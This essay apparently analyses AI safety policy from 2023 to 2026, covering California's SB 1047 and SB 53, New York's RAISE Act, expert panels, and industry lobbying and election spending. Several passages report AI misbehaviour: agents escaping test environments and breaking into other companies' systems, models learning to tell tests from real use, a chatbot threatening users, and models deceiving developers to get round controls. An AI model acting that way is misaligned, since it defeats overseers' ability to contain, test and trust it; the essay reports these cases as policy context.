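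Company opposition seems to have softened, though the trade associations remained opposed. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes, and no frontier developer appears by name on the Senate's list of opponents. After the 2024 veto of SB 1047, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and looked forward to work on new standards the next year, but it then opposed SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which had both signed the request to veto SB 1047, also opposed SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 despite these groups' opposition, so their opposition alone can't explain the earlier veto either.

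Federal politics had changed too. In 2024 Newsom could point to the US AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks. By September 2025 President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, Congress had passed no frontier AI law, and the Senate had voted down a moratorium on state AI laws. A state law was therefore easier to justify under the test in Newsom's veto message.

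The evidence suggests that experts influenced how the law's modest duties were written more than how strong they were. The provisions that disappeared were mostly ones that industry had attacked, and they included the outside checks that the experts wanted. This fits Culpepper's view of business power better than the common view that governments follow researchers. The fit is imperfect because SB 1047 had received a great deal of publicity, which should have weakened business's influence.

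### What the fight did to researchers' support

Nobody surveyed machine learning researchers before and after the campaign for SB 1047, so its effect on their opinions is unknown. However, it does not seem to have turned two of the bill's best-known critics against safety law in general. Li later led a group that recommended compulsory incident reports, and Stoica reviewed the group's draft, when both could have refused or argued for leaving the companies alone.

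The critics had not necessarily changed their minds. In her article, as reprinted by Fortune China (2024), Li applauded some efforts to govern AI and cautioned against others, and Ng had also said that sensible proposals existed. Both researchers seem to have disliked a particular bill, while the trade associations that opposed both bills seem more opposed to regulation itself.

Academic opposition was much less visible in 2025 than in 2024, when several of the most prominent opponents were academics. The Senate's list of SB 53's supporters included the University of California and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell directs, while the listed opponents were all business or trade associations. SB 53 therefore seems to have been more acceptable to researchers, but their silence is weak evidence of support, because academics have little reason to protest a law that hardly affects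 them. The university also stood to gain, because both bills provided for a public computing cluster for researchers, and SB 53 called for it to be part of the university if possible.

Some of SB 1047's supporters may have wanted more than SB 53 offered. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig signed a letter supporting another California bill, SB 813, which they called the best-designed model yet. Advocates who weaken a bill to gain critics' acceptance may lose the enthusiasm of researchers who considered the stronger version the minimum.

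Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, so the fight over SB 1047 did not stop advocates from working with legislators again. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener's office argued that the campaign had forced AI companies to be specific about how they would protect the public. Wiener had an interest in presenting a defeat this way, but he may be right. SB 1047 may also have made SB 53 look moderate. But a bill like SB 53 might have passed in 2024 if the advocates had proposed it first, in which case the fight delayed them by a year.

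### SB 53 in 2026, and New York

SB 53 came into force in January 2026, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. Anyone can read the developers' safety frameworks and transparency reports, while incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records law. The office must produce yearly anonymised summaries starting on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether companies have had no serious incidents or have failed to report them.

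SB 53 also defines a critical incident narrowly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. If their model was large enough to be covered, SB 1047 would have required OpenAI to report any autonomous behaviour that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if someone is killed or injured. An escape without injuries might still count if the model deceived its developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report.

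The narrow definition partly follows expert advice. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a small set of harms, because too many reports can hide the important ones. They also suggested giving agencies the power to widen the definition as they learned more, but SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services that power.

New York's RAISE Act also requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill's sponsor in the State Assembly, Alex Bores, lost a congressional primary in 2026 after groups on both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the race.

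By then politicians in Washington were bargaining over the state laws. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes a draft federal bill that would apply the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI nationwide and make them easier to enforce, in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because of that exchange, and one ran advertisements against a Democratic representative who had helped write it. Leicht, who liked the draft, thought the groups had made a reasonable bet that they could get a better deal later. But he feared that such attacks would discourage politicians who care about safety from proposing compromises.

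## National governments and official expert reports, 2023 to 2026

California's governor picked his own experts after vetoing a bill, but national governments and the United Nations have set up expert bodies that depend less on one politician. If researchers' agreement influences policy, these bodies are a good place to look for the effect, because governments created them to find out what specialists know.

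Bommasani divides what researchers can do for policy into three tasks. They generate evidence when they test a model or collect incident reports. They synthesise evidence when they review many studies, including conflicting ones, and work out what the studies support together. They form consensus when specialists who disagree argue until they find something they can all accept. For example, a review of forty studies on whether a chatbot helps beginners grow a dangerous virus would be a synthesis. Specialists might still disagree about which studies' methods a regulator should trust, and they would have to reach a consensus on that among themselves.

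Bommasani thought that some basic facts about AI, such as what people use the largest models for, were still scarce despite the large volume of research. The NeurIPS conference alone received more than 25,000 papers in 2025.

### How the climate panel reaches agreement

The IPCC does no research of its own. For each report, experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments then decide on the scope, schedule and budget. The bureau, a group of scientists elected by governments, then chooses authors from the nominees. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the bureau looks for a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes, and for some authors who are new to IPCC reports.

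The authors write a first draft from the published literature, and any expert who registers may comment on it. They then write a second draft and a short summary for policymakers, and experts and governments comment on both. Governments comment on the summary again before approving it line by line. They only "accept" the long report behind it, which means they consider the report a balanced assessment but haven't agreed on every sentence.

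Each chapter of an IPCC report has at least two review editors, who check that the authors deal with every comment. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on its Sixth Assessment Report, about 14,000 of them from the last round, in which only governments take part. It publishes the drafts, the experts' comments and the authors' replies with the finished report, so anyone can see how the authors answered a critic, which is impossible with a signed letter.

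The report uses two kinds of label for its findings, confidence and likelihood. Confidence ranges from very low to very high and combines the quality of the evidence with how well the studies agree. Thirty studies that agree perfectly may not justify high confidence if they all share one poor dataset. Results that can be quantified also get a likelihood term with a fixed meaning. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

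The IPCC's procedure would be hard to copy for AI because it is so slow. The IPCC has completed six full assessments since 1988, and an AI assessment that took six years would describe systems no longer in use. On FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, the best AI score rose from 19% to 88% between January 2025 and spring 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

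### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. More than 30 people wrote the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then read a full draft, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers used their comments "where appropriate" and had the final say.

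Governments therefore could not strike out sentences, as they might try to do at an IPCC plenary, but they have not committed themselves to the findings either. A country that merely nominated an adviser can ignore the Safety Report without contradicting itself, whereas one that approved the IPCC's summary line by line would find it awkward to reject the science a year later. The countries listed as nominating advisers for the second edition include China, India and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

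Bommasani notes that the first edition did not require its sources to be peer reviewed. Its writers judged sources themselves, looking for original and influential work that was open about its methods and limitations. They had little choice, since so much of what is known about frontier models comes from the companies that build them.

The team did not aim for consensus, and according to its disclaimer, the text may not represent the views of the chair or any individual writer. The writers included Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who have argued on opposite sides about how much evidence a law needs. They could work on the same synthesis because the team made no policy recommendations.

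Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", which arise with the most capable models. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The drawback is that experts disagree most about extreme risks, so the report is now mainly about the questions on which they are least likely to agree. The team also used forecasts and scenarios to show a range of possible futures, which partly corrects for the IPCC's habit of playing down extreme outcomes.

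The report found that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which made tests before release less reliable. Such a finding may do little to settle policy disputes. A supporter of mandatory testing could cite it as a reason to require better tests, while an opponent could reply that the government would be forcing companies to produce results nobody should trust.

### The UN panel

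The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The resolution passed "by consensus", which in UN usage means only that no country asked for a vote. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 of them, with no more than two from any one country. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their financial and professional interests. UN officials provide administrative help but cannot review or change the findings.

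In February 2026 the United States asked for a vote on appointing the members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She objected to the UN's role in AI, and the panel had not yet made any scientific findings for her to dispute.

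At the same meeting, the British representative urged members to agree on rules for using evidence and handling disagreement, and to publish them. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, four months after its first meeting on 3 March, whereas the IPCC allows years for such work. The 40 members affirmed a "broad consensus", but none had to endorse every point, so a given sentence may not have the support of all 40.

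The panel's list of questions it could not yet answer may be more useful to legislators than its findings. It was unsure how much AI increases the risk of deliberate pandemics and how AI will affect employment. It had found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, but little evidence of how well they work. Experts who agree that AI is dangerous may therefore have no good grounds for choosing among audits, licences and incident reports. The panel is also not allowed to study military uses of AI, so it cannot address some of the dangers that governments worry about most.

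The UN panel and the Safety Report involve some of the same people, so they are not two independent opinions. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may adopt useless rules if they act early or may act too late if they wait. The panel cites the Safety Report for this idea.

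### A consensus process at NeurIPS

Bommasani wanted the field to build its own process at NeurIPS and suggested three trials that would need few resources. A standing group of researchers could work on disputed questions all year and present its conclusions at the conference. The conference could accept papers that survey researchers' opinions or explain why studies conflict. It could also hold a debate on a disputed subject and survey the participants before and after.

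He proposed the tests that regulators rely on as a first subject. Researchers could try to agree on which tests measure what they are supposed to, what each costs, and which dangers have no good test.

Bommasani expected two objections. Many researchers think a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and he replied that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI regulation. Others think the field is too divided, because some researchers expect AI to replace all human labour within a few years while others regard it as an important but normal technology. He replied that climate scientists had also disagreed fiercely. People who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For example, the first Safety Report recorded wide support for asking how much an openly released model adds to existing risk.

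Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. AI companies pay for much of NeurIPS, and their employees attend in large numbers and help run it. Bommasani thought the conference could manage this with rules like the ones it uses for peer review, which keep reviewers from judging close colleagues' work. Such rules would be harder to apply to a question like whether companies should pay for outside audits, because a large part of the field has a stake in the answer.

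If support for an evaluation rose from 50% of the audience before the debate to 80% in the survey afterwards, the increase might reflect better understanding or the influence of one persuasive speaker whom everyone had just heard. The IPCC's written comments and replies make it easier to distinguish between the two.

Bommasani made his proposal before the UN panel existed, and doubted that the panel would survive American opposition. It has survived so far, and its mandate includes recording where scientists agree and disagree. That weakens the case for a separate process at NeurIPS, since he warned that competing processes could split the field. But a panel of 40 people, some of them specialists in law, culture or journalism, can't show what thousands of machine learning researchers would accept.

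### How much evidence a law needs

In 2024 Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and 15 other academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies against it. Their four goals were for researchers and officials to list the ways AI could cause harm, study how much risk it adds in each case, list the possible policies, and plan which to use in which circumstances.

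Casper and colleagues thought these goals were so vague that existing work already met some of them. Their main objection was that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will overlook some dangers. Companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory. A record of success can also mislead when the danger is rare. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

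They distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. In their view, weak evidence may be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because process rules produce evidence.

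A made-up example shows why the two kinds of rule need different amounts of evidence. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a ban on releasing certain models would prevent it but cost $5 billion in lost benefits. The ban is worth having only if the chance of disaster is above 5%. A rule requiring incident reports would cost $50 million and give enough warning to prevent one such disaster in ten, so it is worth having if the chance is above 0.5%. A legislator who thinks the chance is about 2% should therefore pass the reporting rule and hold off on the ban, though the reports may later show that her estimate was too low.

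Casper and colleagues listed 15 process rules and similar measures, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, records of security measures, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15. The United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

They also explained that voluntary reporting falls short because lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers, since an opponent could use the document in court. A company that looks hard for problems may end up worse off than one that doesn't. A law that makes every developer keep records of dangers removes this disadvantage.

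Opponents could object that these rules require more than paperwork. An outside assessment of a frontier model takes specialists and privileged access, and large companies can afford it more easily than their smaller rivals. Casper and colleagues replied that major developers had already promised to do much of this, which is a good answer only for the largest companies. Another objection is the fear that reports would lead to stricter laws. They replied that a democracy shouldn't be protected from information about its own risks, which seems right. A weakness in their case is that reports prevent nothing unless someone in government can understand and act on them.

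The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani's group demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies, so its members could accept the arithmetic above. By mid-2025, leading supporters of evidence-based policy were asking governments to require more disclosure, monitor harm after release and protect outsiders who test models. The two sides still dispute whether calls for more evidence also delay less burdensome rules. Such calls can delay these rules when a bill combines them with more demanding ones, as SB 1047 did, because a single veto stops them all.

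Casper and colleagues also criticised the 2024 article because five of its authors had not disclosed their positions at companies that AI rules might affect. A note was later added to the article to acknowledge that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Readers have reason to want such facts, but they don't change whether the argument about evidence is sound.

### What preceded the government action of 2023

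The order of events gives a rough test of whether agreement among experts explains what governments did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May 2023 | British prime minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk |
| 7 June 2023 | Britain announces an AI safety summit |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
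| 1–2 November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order |
| 29 January 2025 | First full International AI Safety Report |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order on early access to models, and the Commerce Department acts against two Anthropic models |
| 1 July 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test environment |
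| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security |
| 23 November 2026 | Guterres appeals for a global framework |

The events of 2023 appear at first to strongly support the common view that expert consensus shapes AI policy. Many of the field's leading researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Five months later, President Biden's executive order required developers to give the government safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the same week, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park about the dangers of frontier AI.

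The summit is weaker evidence of the statement's influence than the order of events suggests. Sunak and the three company heads had discussed "existential threats" six days before the statement appeared, and his government announced the summit only eight days after it, so officials had probably begun planning the summit before the statement. The company heads also signed the statement, so if it did influence governments, we can't tell whether those governments were following researchers or the companies they were about to regulate.

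Researchers' opinions had hardly changed either. The median estimate of the risk in AI Impacts' surveys was the same in 2023 as in 2016, yet governments paid little attention to the danger before 2023. Researchers' opinions therefore can't by themselves explain why policy changed that year. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a better explanation, because it made AI matter to voters and the press. The statement may have helped by making public what many researchers had said only in surveys and private conversation.

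The statement also proposed no policy, so other people had to supply the order's compute threshold, reporting requirement and legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950. Kingdon's theory would predict this, since a crisis or a burst of attention favours whoever has a workable proposal. Researchers' warnings explain at most part of the order, because it also covered discrimination, privacy and jobs, which the administration had been working on since before ChatGPT.

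### The revocation of 2025

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as the Republican platform had promised in July 2024. No survey shows that researchers had turned against such rules in the meantime, and most of the experts Pew surveyed still worried more about too little regulation than too much. The change of government is enough to explain the timing, without any shift in expert opinion.

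The first full Safety Report, the most thorough synthesis of the evidence, came out nine days later, just as the US government lost interest in it. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris had promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk". Her successor, J.D. Vance, told the Paris summit in February 2025, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety". Bommasani saw this contrast as a reason to seek scientific consensus outside such summits.

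Experts may have had some influence despite the revocation. The new administration kept the government institute that tests frontier models, though it dropped "safety" from the name. Haas expected experts with official posts to outlast the events that brought them in, and the institute's survival may be an example. The institute may equally have survived because a government that wants to lead in AI needs to know what the models can do.

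The order was also easier to cancel than a statute. A president can revoke an executive order with a signature, but repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress. Researchers' support could not protect a rule that depended on one person, though it might protect a statute by making legislators reluctant to repeal it.

### Early access and export controls in 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order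 disclaims any licensing requirement but concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. Other companies may not feel free to refuse a voluntary request after seeing Anthropic forced to withdraw its models.

A change of government can't explain this, because the same president had cancelled the earlier duty to report. The containment failures that companies disclosed in July and August and the UN panel's report both came too late to be the cause. Researchers may have become more worried by then, but the survey that found majority support for slowing or stopping frontier development didn't appear until November.

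Security is the most likely explanation. Export controls are a national security tool, and the UN panel noted that leading developers had begun to hold back models that exceeded their own risk thresholds. In February, the Safety Report had described growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks.

Experts can still influence policy driven by security concerns, since officials learn what a model can do from the people who test it. A few evaluators inside the government or the companies may have alarmed the White House. That would fit Haas's theory of a small network with access to officials, but it would not support the view that governments wait for the field to agree. Outsiders can't check which account is right. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump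 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

### After the containment failures

By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a Washington policy event on 24 August, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold argued that voluntary reports had not been enough. He asked for compulsory incident reports, powers to investigate, and more information about the models companies use internally.

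Casper and colleagues had already put incident reports on their list 18 months earlier, and California's working group had also recommended them. The failures made an existing proposal urgent, which is how a policy window is supposed to work. If a federal reporting law follows, its timing will be a result of the incidents, though specialists may have influenced its wording. The British institute's failure also shows a risk of building expertise inside government, because officials who test dangerous systems can lose control of them too.

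Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

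The signatories promised only to allow outside testing where appropriate, which was much less than the experts had asked for. The UN panel had warned in July that, without rigorous independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", and that remains true under this promise. The experts may have helped to put the subject on the agenda, but the text was probably weak more because the companies had to agree to it than because of any doubt about the evidence.

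Two weeks later Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He could cite the panel's work, and when it was released he had warned that "the cost of waiting is rising" (United Nations, 2026). But he had backed the idea of an international AI agency as early as June 2023, so he did not get the idea from the panel. The panel's report may matter more to governments that had no settled position.

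The panel's first full report is due in 2027, when UN members will also review their 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. If a government changes its position between the report and the review, the science may be the reason. The United States would be the hardest to persuade, because it objected to the panel before the panel published anything.

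## Records of lobbying and of industry influence on experts

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The watchdog POGO found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Since the start of 2024 the three have spent about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) that Meta spent $5.9 million in the July to September quarter, the most of any big technology company.

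In the European Union, companies declare a yearly estimate of their lobbying spending in a public register. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the entries in October 2025 and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023. The table gives their figures for individual companies. Most of the American figures come from the Financial Times, as reported in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

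| Company | US federal lobbying | EU lobbying, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million (July–September 2026) | €10 million |
| Google | About $6.5 million (January–June 2026) | €4.5 million |
| Microsoft | About $5 million (January–June 2026) | €7 million |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million (January–June 2026) | – |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million (January–June 2026) | – |

OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, and their budgets are still larger.

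Even these simple totals are uncertain. POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter of 2026. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic together at $3.17 million for that quarter, with Anthropic alone ahead of Nvidia. If both are right, Nvidia spent about $2.9 million and Anthropic slightly more. That would leave less than $0.3 million for OpenAI in the quarter, although it spent $2.22 million over the first half of the year. One possible reason for the gap is that a company and the lobbying firm it hires both file reports, so adding them up can count the same money twice.

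### What the reports leave out

A US lobbying report gives a single total for all the subjects a company lobbied on. Meta's $5.9 million therefore covers children's safety, privacy and antitrust as well as AI, and nobody outside the company can tell how much was spent on each. The company lists the bills it discussed but does not have to say which side it took. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight, so a combined figure for "AI lobbying" may include money spent on opposing sides.

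US federal lobbying reports omit lobbying in the states, where the fights over SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act took place. They also leave out most advertising, grants to think tanks and universities, and the time of executives who only occasionally talk to officials. Trade associations file separately. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $20 million for the first quarter of 2026. The EU register covers lobbying of EU institutions but not of national governments, which also vote on EU laws.

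Even a complete record of spending would not measure influence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told POGO that the companies are spending so much because Americans are demanding regulation. If he is right, companies spend more when they are under more pressure to accept regulation, which can make lobbying look ineffective even when it works.

Comparing lobbying spending with results can make effective lobbying seem to backfire. Suppose a company opposes ten bills, five with a 70% chance of passing and five with a 10% chance. It lobbies only against the likelier five, which lowers their chance to 50%. On average, half the bills it lobbied against would still pass, compared with a tenth of those it ignored. It is just as easy to overestimate lobbying's effect when a company helps legislators who already agree with it, as Hall and Deardorff expect companies to do.

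### Two requests about the EU's AI Act

In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper about the planned AI Act. Some legislators wanted the Act to treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk, which would have brought strict duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. Time published the paper in June 2023, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world and calling for AI regulation.

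The final AI Act doesn't class general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and Time found that several amendments OpenAI had proposed later appeared in the Parliament's text. This is better evidence of influence than any spending total, but it isn't conclusive. The Act ranks uses of AI by their danger, so legislators had their own reason not to class a model as high-risk without considering its use. The EU still regulated general-purpose models through a separate set of rules, including the duties that begin at 10^25 operations. OpenAI told Time that it had supported a separate category.

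The second request came from smaller companies through their governments. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules on such models with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. The AI start-ups Mistral, from France, and Aleph Alpha, from Germany, had argued against strict rules for their models. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it.

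The final Act imposes binding duties and fines, which the three governments had opposed, but it also includes part of what they wanted. Companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply, and developers of open models that pose no systemic risk are exempt from some documentation duties. The EU register would show little of this lobbying, because the companies' most useful conversations were in Paris and Berlin.

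Specialists themselves disagreed about whether to attach duties to a model or to its uses, and academics who publish open models shared some of Mistral's interests, so neither case was simply a contest between researchers and companies. The companies did best when they asked for a change that fitted the law's existing design and worst when they asked legislators to give up enforcement altogether.

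### Election money in 2026

Companies and their owners can also try to influence who is elected to the offices they lobby. In the United States they do this mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election if they don't coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, as Stan reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

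The Leading the Future network wants light regulation and one federal rulebook that overrides state laws. At its launch in August 2025, it planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back (Fortune, 2025). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a tracker run by the writer Molly White, shows that the network raised $80.8 million, including $75 million from four people. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races, half of it to support Republicans.

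Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. The company gave $20 million to the network's parent organisation, Public First Action, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to one of the super PACs. Citation Needed's *Public First* also lists donations totalling about $2.15 million from five members of Anthropic's technical and research staff. According to the tracker, critics think Anthropic is promoting rules that would benefit its business.

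Election records show spending on both sides of the fight over AI regulation, although Steinhauser told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The records don't clearly show which side spent more. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counted $27.9 million from the light-regulation side by 6 November and $44.4 million from safety groups and populist critics of the industry. White's tracker lists $37.6 million for Leading the Future alone. Part of the difference between the two counts may come from their dates and from which committees each includes.

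Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimated that AI companies and their leaders had given over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The centre campaigns for tighter limits on political money. Its figure measures donations rather than election spending, so it includes money the groups saved or used for other purposes. Leading the Future, for example, gave $5 million to its own advocacy arm, Build American AI, according to NOTUS, and finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

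### Why win rates mislead

Political donors like to quote the share of their candidates who won, but a super PAC can raise that share by giving a little money to many candidates who would win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. Fairshake's spokesman claimed success in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, all 74 Fairshake-backed candidates who were clear or likely favourites won, but only 10 of the 18 in competitive races did.

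*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races that news organisations had called by 4 November. Most of that money came from the crypto industry. Leading the Future spent the most on a competitive general election race in South Carolina, where its affiliates put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

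These defeats don't prove that the money was useless or that it backfired. Democrats won control of Congress, according to Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), so any group that backed many Republicans in close races would have done badly. Gage reports that two populist groups critical of the industry targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. That doesn't prove the groups were effective either, because some of those candidates may have been likely to lose already.

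The advertisements suggest that the donors weren't trying to persuade voters about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that before the Texas primary in March, a Leading the Future affiliate ran an advertisement that called Chris Gober a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior". It mentioned investment in technology to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI. Such an advertisement can give the candidate a reason to be grateful, but it can't change what voters think about safety law.

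It is unclear how much voters cared about AI. An NBC exit poll that Gage cites found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In a poll of more than 6,000 people that Fortune reported in June, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance. People asked directly about a subject tend to agree that it matters, and many of the exit poll's respondents may have been thinking of a data centre near their home. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but none of those measures concerned compute thresholds or safety tests, so they are poor evidence of what voters want from technical AI policy.

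### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a candidate in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Bores, a former engineer at the software company Palantir, had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly and wanted to write more AI safety rules in Congress, according to NOTUS. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. The Democratic arm of Public First spent $15.03 million supporting him, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Including other safety groups, spending on his side totaled about $19 million, Rogelberg reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

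On 23 June Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulations as Bores and told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from them.

Bores lost even though his side spent more than twice as much as his attackers. AI money wasn't the only money in the race, as former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million in support of Lasher, the favourite. According to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), the many advertisements had mainly made Bores better known in a crowded field. The attacks may have helped him reach second place.

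Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost his race for Congress, though the group's spending may not have caused his defeat, and the winner shares his views on AI. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's approval can expect to be attacked, but can also expect help from groups such as Public First.

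The election result can't show whether that signal worked. To find out, one would have to check whether fewer of the state legislators who had considered sponsoring a frontier AI bill went on to sponsor one after the attacks on Bores began, especially those who hoped to run for Congress. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that future candidates would be scared away from AI safety. Altman, whose colleague was one of the largest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

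### Safety advocates' money and methods

Funding on the safety side is no easier to trace. Public First's Democratic super PAC had raised $20.74 million by the end of September. According to Transformer's records, $15.4 million of that came from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Anthropic chose to disclose its $20 million, but the other backers are unknown. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm with undisclosed donors, though the money in its super PACs comes mostly from named people.

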